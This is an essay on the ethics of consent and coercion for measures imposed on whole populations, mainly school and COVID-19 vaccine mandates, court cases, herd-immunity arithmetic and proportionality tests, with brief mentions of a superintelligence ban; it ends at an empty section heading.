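# Consent and coercion when a technology or safety measure is imposed on everyone

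## Consent, coercion and the grounds for overriding refusal

The ethics of consent and coercion concerns when one party may do something to other people, or make them do something, without their agreement. An individual's refusal carries far more weight in a clinic than in decisions that affect a whole town. A patient can refuse an operation, and the surgeon must then not perform it, even if the advice to have it was sound. A resident cannot veto a power station's emissions or a council's plan to build a road past their home. The resident can vote, object or move away, but a plan that goes ahead affects everyone who stays.

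The difference matters a great deal in a transformative transition, a period when new technology changes the conditions of life for everyone, quickly and perhaps irreversibly. A transition technology is a technology or safety measure proposed as a way to bring a whole population safely through such a period. Examples include treatments to make people behave more morally, surveillance of everyone, and a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks). These measures would apply even to people who refuse them.

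### Valid consent

Informed consent is permission from a competent person who understands the proposal, is free to refuse it and can usually withdraw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, doctors may not carry out a substantial intervention on a competent adult who has not agreed to it, even when it would help her, when other people would benefit, or when she agreed several times before changing her mind. The exception is severe danger to third parties. Doctors may not give a blood transfusion to a Jehovah's Witness of sound mind who refuses it, even if she could die without it.

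If a patient is not competent to decide, doctors follow her earlier instructions or ask a proxy to decide. To be informed, a patient needs to know only the main risks, benefits and alternatives. She must be free to refuse without being threatened, but her options need not be pleasant. A sick person who takes a harsh drug because the alternative is death still consents to it. A patient can also withdraw her consent and stop a treatment she agreed to earlier. Most other decisions are harder to reverse; for example, someone who has sold a car or cast a vote cannot take it back.

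The conditions for valid consent are harder to meet when a technology affects a whole population. Some risks are too complicated to explain well, and some experiences change a person's values so much that nobody can grasp them beforehand. A treatment that altered people's moral motives would be a clear example. Withdrawal may also be physically impossible, since a volunteer can leave a drug trial but nobody can opt out of a change to the atmosphere.

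Governments make most public policy without individual consent. New traffic regulations can change the number of deaths on a country's roads, but hardly anyone thinks each citizen must agree to them. Many people accept smoke-free bars even where the law adds to the stigma of smoking partly to make smokers quit, but most would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient's smell for the same purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from such cases that the need for consent comes in degrees, increasing with an intervention's risk, its impact and how much it depends on disputed values.

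Transition technologies would score high on all of those, which is a reason to hold them to a higher standard than a traffic law. They would also operate as public policy, for which governments rarely seek each person's consent. The usual substitute is collective consent, in which a group agrees through a procedure such as a vote and the result binds members who disagreed. Some philosophers appeal instead to tacit consent, or to hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under stated conditions.

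### Coercion, and what lies short of it

A robber who demands money at gunpoint coerces the victim. Philosophers disagree about whether a police officer does the same by threatening to shoot a gunman who will not drop his weapon. Kiener's *Coercion* describes two camps. On moralised views, only an illegitimate threat coerces, so the robber coerces and the officer does not. On non-moralised views, both coerce, and whether either acts wrongly is a separate question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the most common position is probably a middle one, on which coercion always counts against an act but other facts can outweigh it.

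Johnson, Abdool Karim and Silva (2026), in *Beyond Good and Bad*, defend using the neutral sense of coercion in public health. They argue that the moralised view is circular, since a person calls robbery coercive because it is wrong, and then wrong because it is coercive. They also compare two policies in American schools. The closures of 2020 left families no choice but drew little protest. When officials ordered schools to reopen in 2021, and teachers who stayed away risked their jobs, critics attacked the orders for forcing teachers to comply. Since both policies were coercive, Johnson and colleagues infer that the complaint stood in for a judgement about whether it was fair to trade adults' health against children's education. This inference relies on their reading of public reaction during a frightening year, so it is more useful as an illustration than as proof.

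The neutral sense of coercion, making people act against their will by force or threat, is more useful for judging mandates because it leaves open whether they are justified. A quarantine order and a mugging are both coercive in this sense. Johnson and colleagues also deny that limiting freedom is bad in itself, but one can use the word neutrally without accepting that, and still count lost liberty against a mandate. However, as Kiener notes, supporters of the neutral sense admit that they cannot say directly when coercion voids consent. A threat to break someone's window, for example, may be a wrongful interference yet too slight to invalidate their signature on a contract.

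Governments can change behaviour in many ways short of force. A city that wants fewer cars in its centre could use persuasion by explaining the damage they do, offer incentives such as free bus passes, exclude older cars from certain streets, fine their drivers, or resort to force and tow the cars away. Giubilini (2020), in *Vaccination ethics*, ranks vaccination policies in much the same order.

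A mandate is a legal requirement backed by a penalty or by exclusion from something, and it need not involve physical force. The World Health Organization's policy brief *COVID-19 and mandatory vaccination* (2022) distinguishes requiring people to be vaccinated outright from requiring it as a condition of doing a certain job or attending a school. Nearly all real vaccination mandates are conditional.

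However, the boundaries between these steps are not sharp. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, imagine a tax of a million per cent on sugary drinks, which would effectively ban them for most buyers. Similarly, a rule that bars people from most jobs if they refuse leaves them little practical choice. On some accounts, even an incentive is coercive if it is too large to turn down.

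### Four grounds for overriding refusal

The state fines drivers for speeding, even though speeding usually hurts nobody, because it exposes other people to a chance of harm, which is called risk imposition. The classic defence of such laws is the harm principle from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may limit a person's liberty against their will only to prevent harm to others. The principle needs a threshold, since careful driving also kills people occasionally and is not punished. According to Giubilini, a common answer is that preventing a risk to others justifies a restriction at least when the burden on the restricted person is small.

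Seat-belt laws mostly protect the person who wears the belt. Mill held that a competent adult's own good is a reason for "persuading him, or entreating him, but not for compelling him". Modern states compel people anyway, and writers do not always say on what ground. Sørensen, Di Nucci and colleagues (2025), in *Free to err?*, list seat belts beside speed limits as applications of the harm principle. Seat belts fit that principle only if the injuries of unbelted people burden others, for instance by filling hospital beds.

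Sørensen and colleagues also argue openly from the refuser's own good. They start from 18 unvaccinated Danish patients on heart-lung support for COVID-19, with an average age of 46, of whom eleven died. They conclude that the state should first try to reason with people who refuse, and may stop them from endangering themselves if they offer no reason, or only reasons that others cannot share. That is a demanding standard for a refusal to meet. Medical ethics protects a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood, even though most people cannot share the reasons for it.

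Fairness is a separate ground from harm for overriding refusal, and it covers cases that the harm principle misses. A passenger who skips the fare does not stop the trains or noticeably harm the other passengers, but he unfairly enjoys a service that others pay for. The problem is worst with public goods such as clean air, which people can enjoy without contributing and which one person's enjoyment does not use up. If no one contributed, the good would disappear, so states collect taxes and fine evaders. *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics* argues that one more vaccinated person often makes no significant difference to whether a community is protected, and that the demand on that person is then to contribute fairly to a joint effort.

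The duty of easy rescue applies when someone can prevent a grave harm by making only a small sacrifice. *The moral obligation to be vaccinated* takes up Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and ought to wade in, though it will muddy his clothes. He has this duty even though he did not cause the danger. Almost everyone accepts the duty as a moral one, but enforcing it takes a further argument, since people also have a moral duty not to lie to their friends and hardly anyone wants the police to enforce it.

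How far this ground extends depends on the size of the sacrifice, and people disagree about how to measure that. *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination* counts only the objective cost, such as the chance of injury, and leaves out the distress of a person with a moral or religious objection, because otherwise anyone could escape any duty by objecting strongly enough. Freedom of conscience then becomes a separate question. The proposal is at least workable for a vaccine, but it looks much weaker for a treatment meant to change people's characters, because the refuser would be objecting to the treatment's intended effect.

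### Necessity, restriction and proportion

Even when there is a ground for overriding refusal, a particular measure may be a bad way of acting on it, so public health ethics adds further tests. A measure meets the necessity test if its aim cannot be achieved without the burdens it imposes. The least restrictive alternative test requires governments to choose the mildest measure that would achieve the aim. Under the proportionality test, the burdens on the people bound by the measure must not be excessive for the good it adds. Julian Savulescu's four-factor test for coercion combines these ideas with the requirements that the problem be grave and the measure safe and effective.

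Allen and Selgelid show that the principles of necessity and least restriction overlap almost completely. Suppose that paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment works as well as detaining them until they finish it. Detention is then unnecessary because a less burdensome measure would achieve the same result. Looking for the least restrictive alternative involves the same comparison, with the burden measured as loss of liberty. But the comparison works only between equally effective measures. If detention cured more people than payment did, someone would have to judge whether the extra cures justified the extra confinement, which is a question of proportionality rather than necessity.

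The type of measure also does not determine how restrictive it is. Allen and Selgelid compare a 20 per cent tax on large sugary drinks, levied only in poor districts, with a nationwide ban that would prevent as much obesity. A ban is normally more restrictive than a tax, but this tax falls entirely on the people least able to bear it, so the ban may be less restrictive. Giubilini adds that "least restrictive" is ambiguous. It can mean the least loss of liberty or the least risk of harm to the population, and a policy that does well on one reading may do badly on the other.

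WHO holds that the case for a mandate is weaker if milder measures would work soon enough. It also recommends sunset clauses, which state the conditions under which a mandate would end. A sunset clause works only if someone can undo the measure, which may not be possible in a transformative transition.

### Four forms of imposition

Measures imposed on a population differ in how far they let people refuse. A state that requires everyone to do something, such as get vaccinated, usually lets people refuse and accept a penalty, so much of the argument is about how severe the penalty may be. Removing people from a place to build a dam or test a weapon puts the heaviest burden on a few, often for the benefit of others who don't have to move. Those who refuse to leave are eventually forced out by the police or, in the case of a dam, by the rising water.

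Measures that expose everyone, with no way to opt out, are a different case. If a government sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, nobody would have to do anything, so strictly there would be no coercion, but there would be no individual consent either. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Responding to public health threats* observes that people cannot wholly avoid infection except by withdrawing from society. Even withdrawal would not help them avoid a change to the atmosphere. Exemptions for conscientious objectors, which can soften a mandate, would also be impossible. Critics of the attempt to build superintelligence think it likewise exposes everyone without their consent or a way to opt out.

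A ban that restricts only a few people can also affect everyone. A ban on advanced AI would coerce a fairly small number of companies and researchers, but the rest of the world would avoid any dangers and miss any benefits the technology would have brought. Counting only the people threatened with penalties would miss most of what is at stake.

### The baseline problem

Whether a measure burdens people or relieves them depends on what it is compared with. Robert Nozick's 1969 article on coercion gives the standard example, which Kiener retells. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick called these two standards the statistical and the moral baseline.

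Whether a public policy imposes a risk or reduces one also depends on what it is compared with. A safety measure might give each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury but avert a coming danger that would otherwise give each of them a 1 in 100 chance. The measure adds risk compared with life today but greatly reduces it compared with the future people would face otherwise. WHO makes the second kind of comparison when it warns that delaying a mandate until every milder option has failed may lead to more deaths, and that people may be less free without a mandate if having one would let a government reopen schools and businesses. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics puts doing nothing on the lowest rung of its ladder of interventions and calls it "an active choice". *A balanced intervention ladder (2015)* objects that the Council's ladder still assumes people have most autonomy when the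 state leaves them alone, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which an intervention can increase autonomy as well as reduce it.

So inaction needs a defence too. But the expected future is the right baseline only if a forecast supports it. Epidemiologists can check their forecasts against earlier outbreaks, while forecasts of a transformative transition have far less of a record behind them. The baseline also depends on who is causing the danger. In an example from the philosopher David Zimmerman, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer prevents anyone on an island from building a boat, then offers a destitute islander work at a pittance. The job is better than destitution, but Zimmerman considers the offer coercive because he compares it with the life the islander could have had without the employer's interference. A health ministry can fairly treat an epidemic it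 did not cause as part of the situation, but a company that asks people to accept a safeguard against its own product cannot treat the product that way unless the danger would have come anyway.

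## Childhood vaccination as a condition of school entry

Every American state requires children to have certain vaccinations before they attend school or childcare (Sheridan, *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*, 2026). Parents can refuse, and no official will vaccinate the child by force, but the child may lose a school place or the parents may be fined. School vaccination is an unusually favourable case for a mandate because the main vaccines have been used for decades and epidemiologists can estimate how many people need to be vaccinated.

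### The court cases

On 27 February 1902, as smallpox spread in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's board of health ordered vaccination for all residents who lacked protection. State law allowed cities to require it. Anyone over 21 who refused had to pay five dollars, according to the opinion in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), available on Justia. The law exempted children whom a doctor certified as unfit for vaccination.

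Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused vaccination because he and his son had reacted badly to earlier vaccinations and he thought the law unreasonable and arbitrary, according to Ballotpedia's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*. The city fined him five dollars, and in 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld the law, with two justices dissenting. The majority held that a state may restrict individual liberty under its police power, the general power to protect public health and safety.

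In a passage that the Curry TB Center (2023) reprints, the Court allowed judges to intervene against health board regulations "so arbitrary and oppressive in particular cases" that they wronged someone. It also told judges to presume that the legislature intended exceptions that would prevent such results. A person whom the vaccine would seriously injure could therefore have a defence that the statute did not mention, though the Court did not accept Jacobson's history of bad reactions as one.

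His case involved an adult, a modest fine and an ongoing epidemic. In *Zucht v. King* (1922), the Court also allowed states to require vaccination for school attendance even when no disease was spreading. States still have that power, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026).

The leading European case came from the Czech Republic, where parents must by law vaccinate their children against nine diseases. Pavel Vavřička had not vaccinated his two children against polio, hepatitis B and tetanus. Courthouse News reported that his fine was 3,500 crowns, about a third of the maximum. According to Toebes's *Introductory Note to Vavřička v. Czech (Eur. Ct. H.R.)*, he was one of six applicants to the European Court of Human Rights, and the other five cases concerned children whom nurseries had turned away.

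In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that neither the fine nor the exclusion from nursery violated the right to respect for private life. Czech law allowed exemptions and gave parents procedural safeguards. The state monitored the safety of the vaccines, and doctors checked each child for medical reasons not to vaccinate. The court did not consider the fine excessive. It accepted that the younger children had lost an important opportunity to develop by missing nursery, but the loss was temporary, because primary schools admitted children regardless of their vaccinations. The court also gave the Czech state a wide "margin of appreciation", the latitude it leaves to national governments.

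The point about primary schools matters if anyone cites the judgment in support of American laws, which can keep an unvaccinated child out of the classroom for all their school years. A longer exclusion would need a stronger justification than the Czech one did. A fine falls on the parent who made the decision, but exclusion makes the child suffer for the parent's non-compliance, a problem the legal scholar Marthe Goudsmit discusses in *Mandatory vaccination and the infringement of children's article 8 rights*.

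Tetanus does not pass from person to person, so a parent who refuses the vaccine endangers only the child. Protecting other people therefore cannot justify the requirement, though protecting the child might.

### The herd-immunity threshold

For diseases that do spread between people, a short calculation shows how many need to be immune. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Suppose that a fraction p of the population is immune and that people mix at random. The infected person meets as many people as before, but only a fraction 1 − p of them can catch the disease, so the average number of new infections falls to R0 × (1 − p). An outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1:

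R0 × (1 − p) < 1, and therefore p > 1 − 1/R0.

Epidemiologists usually put R0 for measles between 12 and 18, which gives a herd immunity threshold of about 92 per cent (1 − 1/12) to 94 per cent (1 − 1/18). Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97 per cent of the people who get them, so coverage has to be slightly above the threshold, at roughly 95 to 97 per cent. Health officials generally aim for 95 per cent.

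Small changes in immunity near the threshold have large effects. If a disease has an R0 of 15 and 95 per cent of people are immune, each case leads to 0.75 new ones on average, and 100 initial cases lead to about six in the tenth round of transmission. If 92 per cent are immune, each case leads to 1.2 new ones, and the tenth round has about 600.

According to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026), the share of American kindergarten children who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from 95 per cent in 2019–20 to 92 per cent in 2025–26. In November 2026 the country lost the measles-elimination status it had held since 2000. By then it had recorded 5,412 cases that year and ten deaths, compared with fewer than 300 cases in 2024.

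The calculation supports a mandate because the margin for refusal is narrow, but it also shows that not every child needs to be vaccinated. At a target of 95 per cent, five children in every hundred can go without the vaccine. Some of the five will be children who cannot have it for medical reasons, and the few others can be children whose parents object. Requiring 100 per cent would override those parents for very little extra protection.

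That margin is safe only if the refusers live far apart, but they often live close together. *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines* (Curtis, 2026) describes a measles outbreak that spread among New York's Orthodox Jewish communities in 2018 and 2019. A state can meet its target on average while coverage in one town or congregation is far too low to stop an outbreak.

### Pierik and Verweij's argument

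In their 2024 book *Inducing Immunity?*, the legal philosopher Roland Pierik and the ethicist Marcel Verweij defend compulsory childhood vaccination, taking account of both sides of this calculation. *Précis of Inducing Immunity?* (Pierik and Verweij, 2026) sets out their argument in twenty steps.

The harm principle is hard to apply to vaccine refusal. Parents who want protection for their child can have the child vaccinated, so it is not obvious whom another family's refusal harms. Part of the answer is that some people cannot rely on vaccination for protection. Babies are too young for the measles vaccine, and disease, ageing or drugs that suppress the immune system can remove immunity a person once had. These people depend on the immunity of those around them.

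Refusal also weakens the collective effort that produces this protection. If some parents opt out without consequences, other hesitant parents will follow, and coverage will eventually be too low to stop an outbreak. Pierik and Verweij conclude that refusal is harmful enough to fall under the harm principle. So far they have shown only that the state may consider restricting refusal.

Whether the state should compel vaccination depends on proportionality. Compulsion limits freedom of conscience, bodily integrity and the right to family life, while coverage of 90 to 95 per cent is enough to protect everyone. As long as enough parents vaccinate their children voluntarily, the state has no sufficient reason to compel the rest. Pierik and Verweij therefore want countries with voluntary programmes to pass a law in advance that sets a minimum vaccination rate and specifies how the state will restrict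 opting out if coverage falls below it. The government might first require vaccination for day care, then extend the rule to school-age children if that is not enough.

A law of this kind lets the public debate compulsion before an emergency, and anyone can check the published figures to see whether the government may act. The drawback is delay, because unvaccinated children accumulate while coverage is falling, and a new rule for day care doesn't cover those who have already left. A cautious legislature would therefore have to set the minimum somewhat above the threshold.

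Pierik and Verweij reject religious and philosophical exemptions, which are common in the United States. They doubt that any state can design one that is both workable and fair. Too many parents will use an exemption that is easy to get. A stricter one requires officials to decide which beliefs deserve it, but a democratic state is supposed to be neutral between doctrines. New York used to exempt families with "genuine and sincere religious beliefs" against vaccination, but not atheists with equally deep objections.

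Pierik and Verweij's scheme allows refusal for any reason while coverage is high, but only for medical reasons when it is low. This is neutral between non-medical reasons, but it is hard on a small religious group that has always refused and did not cause the fall in coverage. The threshold would still leave room for a few refusals, which a state could even distribute by lottery. Under the scheme, though, objectors can only keep their children at home when coverage is low, and bear the burden of doing so.

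### Objections and replies

The philosopher Justin Bernstein doubts that refusing a vaccine is harmful in the required sense, because an outbreak needs many refusals and a single one makes no meaningful difference to others as long as herd immunity holds. Responding in *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, Verweij and Pierik (2026) admit that the causal link between one refusal and an outbreak is very weak. They now argue that protection against serious infection is itself a basic interest of children, so a parent who refuses it for a child sets back that interest whether or not anyone falls ill.

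Verweij and Pierik also think the state should weigh several smaller harms together, even if each is slight. When parents refuse vaccination, their child is less safe and may infect others, the community has a permanent gap in its protection, and other parents see that they can opt out too.

The appeal to a basic interest is persuasive for the refuser's own child, who loses protection, but less so for strangers. In a town where 96 per cent of children have had the vaccine, one more refusal barely changes anyone else's risk, so Bernstein's objection applies again. It is also odd to penalise parents for the example they set, because that harm depends on other people's decisions. A family that refuses quietly influences hardly anyone, while a vaccinated celebrity who campaigns against vaccines may persuade thousands without breaking any mandate. The argument from fairness avoids this difficulty.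 But Verweij and Pierik chose the harm principle, partly because policymakers and the public already accept it, while a theory of justice would need its own defence.

Lucie White, another critic, worries that such a broad idea of harm would justify far more than vaccination. If obesity uses up scarce health care that other patients need, the state might claim the right to control what people eat. Verweij and Pierik reply that such control would be disproportionate. Vaccination takes one or a few appointments, which officials can easily verify. Compulsory obesity prevention would govern people's meals and exercise for decades and require constant breaches of their privacy. Nobody could be sure that a particular person who refused would become obese or need extra care.

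This is a good answer about obesity, and it would count even more strongly against universal surveillance, which consists of constant monitoring. But Verweij and Pierik concede a lot by acknowledging that their version of the principle lacks Mill's strict line and that the judgement about proportionality is decisive. People who do not trust their government to make that judgement get less protection from this version than from Mill's.

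Govert den Hartogh objects that the book has no clear account of coercion. Verweij and Pierik agree, and they adopt his view that a policy coerces people only if it threatens something they are entitled to, which is close to Nozick's moral baseline. They apply this view to pandemic rules about who may enter a restaurant, but it also applies to schools. Children are normally entitled to an education, so on this account excluding them is coercive, and a government must still justify it even if it describes a school place as a benefit offered in return for vaccination.

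### The Kantian alternative

Bernstein has defended mandates on other grounds, including Immanuel Kant's political philosophy. In *Kantian political philosophy, coercion, and public health* (2025), van Dijk and Bernstein explain that Kantians understand freedom as independence, which means that each person sets their own ends and nobody is subject to another person's choice. Coercion interferes with independence, either by using people's powers for someone else's purposes or by injuring those powers. It is normally wrong, but it can be rightful when it stops someone from taking away another person's freedom. Kantians call such coercion a "hindrance to a hindrance to freedom". For example, a kidnapping victim does her captor no wrong if she forces her way out.

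Van Dijk and Bernstein's main example is the right to use public spaces safely. They argue that people who could act freely only in their own homes would have little independence, so everyone has this right and the state must secure it. If too few people are vaccinated, babies and people with weak immune systems cannot go out safely, and the state may impose a mandate if that is the best way to change this. They compare refusers to a group of motorists who insist on driving tanks. Together, the tanks fill the public roads with potholes and make driving much riskier for everyone else, so the state may keep them off the road.

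Kantians also argue that mandates make vulnerable people less dependent on the choices of others. A single refusal has little effect, which is a bigger problem for the harm principle than for the Kantian approach. Kantians hold that the state may make people contribute to the conditions of equal freedom without showing what each contribution achieves, just as it taxes everyone to build roads.

It is less clear how safe a public space has to be. Flu makes a crowded train dangerous for some passengers, and a government could protect them with rules far stricter than any school mandate. Van Dijk and Bernstein argue that the state has the authority to settle where one person's right to a public space ends and another's begins, but a legislature cannot tell from this argument where to draw the line. School exclusion also involves a tension, because it makes the classroom safe for vulnerable children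 by closing it to unvaccinated ones.

### Do mandates raise coverage?

Van Dijk and Bernstein assume that a mandate would reduce refusal. Some critics expect the opposite, because compulsion could destroy trust in vaccines. Pierik and Verweij answer that coverage rose in every Western country that adopted a mandatory policy in the past ten years. That is reasonable evidence against a large backlash, but it does not prove that the mandates caused the increase. Governments often adopt mandates after an outbreak, when publicity and fear would lead more parents to vaccinate their children anyway.

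The summary gives no figures for individual countries, so the size of the increases is unclear. A better test would compare each country with similar countries that kept voluntary programmes during the same years.

Childhood vaccination coverage in the United States fell recently even though every state required vaccination for school entry. Parents who can claim a religious objection can easily avoid most of these requirements. Only five states allow no religious exemption, according to Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption* (2026).

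### The disputes in Maine and Florida

In Maine, one of the five, the legislature repealed religious and philosophical exemptions in 2019, after vaccination rates had fallen below the level experts recommend. NPR reports that 71 per cent of voters approved the change in a referendum a year later. This is a fairly strong form of collective consent, because people voted on the specific rule and not just for a party that supported it.

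The rule also applies to parents such as James Childs, who believes that some vaccines are sinful because of their connection with abortion. Manufacturers grow the viruses for certain vaccines in cells descended from fetal tissue collected decades ago. Childs's son lacks two required vaccinations and could not start eighth grade at his public school in August 2026, so Childs now pays for remote lessons. He sued and asked the courts to let his son attend while the case continued. A district judge refused, and a divided appeals court upheld that decision on 3 November.

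On 3 December 2026 the US Supreme Court also denied his emergency request, in a brief, unsigned order. KTBB's *Supreme Court rejects emergency appeal for religious exemption* (2026) notes that Justices Neil Gorsuch and Samuel Alito would have granted the exemption for the time being. The lawsuit continues, and the Court has yet to rule on whether Maine must offer religious exemptions. It had refused similar requests from a mother in California in October 2025 and another in New York in September 2026, according to Mark's *Supreme Court declines Catholic mother's bid for son's vaccine exemption in N.Y.*

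Childs accepts that Maine may require vaccination, but argues that a state that excuses some children on medical grounds must also excuse others on religious grounds. A group of Amish plaintiffs makes much the same argument against New York, which fined three of their schools a total of $118,000 in 2022. Under *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a law may burden religious practice if it is neutral and applies generally, and Curtis reports that two federal courts upheld New York's law. The Supreme Court then asked the appeals court to reconsider in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), which gave religious parents a right to withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with LGBTQ themes. The appeals court upheld the law again, and the justices will decide within weeks whether to hear the case.

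States have a good reason to treat medical and religious exemptions differently. A medical exemption serves the law's purpose by protecting a child whom the vaccine might injure, whereas a religious exemption only lowers coverage. But an unvaccinated child can spread measles whatever the reason for the exemption. If a state grants many medical exemptions and would need to grant only a handful of religious ones, refusing the religious ones is harder to defend on public health grounds.

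Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and its surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, who has likened vaccine mandates to slavery, launched a campaign to end them in September 2025. Sheridan reports that the campaign stalled in April 2026, when the Republican speaker of the state House, Daniel Perez, refused to bring the issue to the floor. Perez said he was concerned about children attending school without vaccines "that have been working for decades".

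The health department then tried to change the requirements by regulation. In August it proposed dropping four vaccines from the list for public and private schools, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida proposes dropping 4 vaccines from school entry requirements* (2026). It had also planned an exemption for moral and ethical beliefs but removed it by October, according to Sexton's *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration's proposed vax rule* (2026). The Florida Academy of Family Physicians and several individuals challenged the proposal, arguing that the department had not followed proper procedures. The state has paused its plans, and the hearing on the challenge is set for December 14–18, according to WUSF's *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18* (2026).

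The Florida dispute shows that the consent problem remains when a state withdraws a mandate. Parents who object to vaccines would have more freedom, but babies and children with weak immune systems would face a higher risk of infection, which nobody has asked their families to accept.

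## COVID-19 vaccine mandates for adults

School mandates cover vaccines that doctors have used for decades. In late 2021, several governments had to decide whether to require adults to take vaccines that had been available to most people for only a few months, against a virus that was still changing. Hospitals were filling up, so waiting for better evidence could also do harm.

### The four-factor test

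The philosopher Julian Savulescu published the four-factor test in *Good reasons to vaccinate* (2020), a month before Britain began vaccinating the public. He argued that there is a strong case for a mandate if the disease is a grave threat to public health, the vaccine is safe and effective, a mandate has a better balance of benefits and drawbacks than the alternatives, and the level of coercion is proportionate. He arranged the conditions as a decision tree, so a policy must meet all four to pass.

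Each condition involves a value judgement. By September 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 877 people per million in Belgium, one of the worst-hit countries, and the average age of those who died was 80. Savulescu accepted for the sake of argument that this was grave, but noted that the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people and struck the young. No vaccine is perfectly safe, so someone also has to decide how much risk, and how much uncertainty about that risk, is acceptable.

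The third condition requires comparing a mandate with a government's other options, such as tracing contacts, locking down certain groups or paying people to get vaccinated. Savulescu thought payment might be the better policy while little was known about side effects. In his view, offering money is not coercive because it adds an option without removing any, whereas a fine takes something away. He also argued that a vaccine safe enough to offer for free is safe enough to offer with a payment.

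A mandate is proportionate if its extra benefit over the next best policy justifies its extra coercion. If a mandate would save 1,000 lives, and free transport and walk-in clinics would save 900, only the additional 100 lives count towards justifying the penalties.

The four conditions leave open whether there is a limit to the burden a policy may impose on one person. Savulescu describes two views in *Mandatory Morality*, a blog post that extends the test to moral enhancement. On a relative view, any burden, even death, can be proportionate if the benefit to others is large enough. On an absolute view, some burdens are too great to impose whatever the benefit. The choice between these views seldom matters for vaccination, since the expected burden on each person is small.

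### Why Savulescu supported a mandate only for older people

Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, recalls applying the test to COVID-19. He concluded that a mandate was justifiable only for people over about 65, because the disease killed mainly the elderly and the vaccines were poor at preventing transmission.

The risk of dying from COVID-19 rose steeply with age. Williams (2021), in *The Ethics of Selective Mandatory Vaccination for COVID-19*, cites estimates that the virus killed between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 infected children aged five to nine, but about 8 per cent of infected people over 80. If both groups were equally likely to catch the virus and the vaccine worked equally well in both, vaccinating one person over 80 would prevent as many deaths as vaccinating at least 800 young children. People over 65 accounted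 for 92.5 per cent of COVID-19 deaths in England.

Weak protection against transmission undermines the usual argument for vaccinating everyone else. Suppose that a vaccine blocks 30 per cent of transmission and that each case would otherwise lead to three more. Even with the whole population vaccinated, each case would lead to about two more, so vaccinating the young would slow the outbreak without producing herd immunity, which is the main reason for school mandates.

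Williams argues that the purpose of a vaccine mandate for older people is to prevent harm to others, not to protect older people from themselves. When many older people fall seriously ill at once, they fill hospitals that other patients need, and governments respond with lockdowns that close schools and disrupt cancer screening. Vaccinating the people most likely to need hospital care prevents much of that harm. Older people also give up less by complying, because the vaccine is clearly in their own interest. The balance of benefit and risk was less certain for young men, because doctors had linked some of the vaccines to heart inflammation in that group.

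Williams's argument works only while hospitals are under strain. If an unvaccinated 80-year-old falls ill when there are beds to spare, she doesn't deprive anyone else of care, and the main remaining reason to compel her is her own good. The argument also depends on how many older people are already vaccinated. More than 90 per cent of over-65s in the UK had a first dose within six months, so a mandate there could have reached at most one in ten of them. In about a quarter of American counties, by contrast, fewer than 70 per cent of over-65s had had a dose by October 2021.

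### A deadlier disease and a better vaccine

Savulescu also imagined a "Superflu" that kills 10 per cent of people at every age. If a vaccine blocked 90 per cent of transmission, applying the test would lead to a different conclusion. If each case would lead to three others, vaccinating about three-quarters of the population would stop the outbreak. An age limit would make little sense, since a 20-year-old would be in as much danger as an 80-year-old and could protect other people by getting vaccinated. Even a vaccine that seriously injured 1 person in 10,000 would be far safer than the infection. Heavy penalties could be proportionate, because the main alternative might be months of lockdown.

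However, a disease this frightening might make a mandate unnecessary. Sørensen and colleagues expect that people would comply if vaccination were the only way to avert something like an Ebola outbreak that killed half of those who fell ill. If 95 per cent of adults already wanted the vaccine, a mandate would add little and could fail Savulescu's third condition. Coercion would achieve most against a virus that is deadly to some people but barely noticeable to those who spread it, because they would have little reason of their own to get vaccinated.

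### Austria's general mandate

Austria went further than any other country in the European Union. It locked down unvaccinated people on 15 November 2021 and everyone else a week later. The government announced a vaccine mandate for all adults during the same surge in infections, according to AP's *Austrian COVID vaccine mandate to remain suspended in summer*. The law took effect on 5 February 2022. According to the Austrian Constitutional Court (2022), residents over 18 who refused vaccination would face fines of up to €3,600 from 16 March, after an information period. The law allowed medical exemptions and ruled out vaccination by force. It was due to expire in 2024, Jungle World reported.

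By the time the law took effect, the Omicron variant had displaced Delta. Infections reached record levels, but a smaller share of patients became severely ill. On 8 March, an expert commission set up under the law recommended a suspension. The health minister suspended the mandate from 12 March, four days before the first fines could have begun. The ministry later extended the suspension to the end of August because the commission still thought enforcement would be disproportionate.

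On 23 June the members of parliament Wöginger and Maurer (2022) moved to repeal the law. In their motion they stressed that they were dropping only the legal duty and did not mean to belittle what vaccination had achieved. The lower house voted for repeal on 7 July, and the upper house, the Austrian Bundesrat (2022), raised no objection a week later. Austria never fined anyone for breaking the mandate.

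Also on 23 June, the Constitutional Court dismissed a challenge from an unvaccinated man in Vienna. The judges called compulsory vaccination a particularly severe interference with physical integrity, which a government could justify only if it was indispensable. They upheld the law because it required the minister to keep checking whether the mandate was still necessary, and the minister had suspended it. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Austria could have fined people at the height of the surge.

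### Narrower mandates in Italy, Greece and the United States

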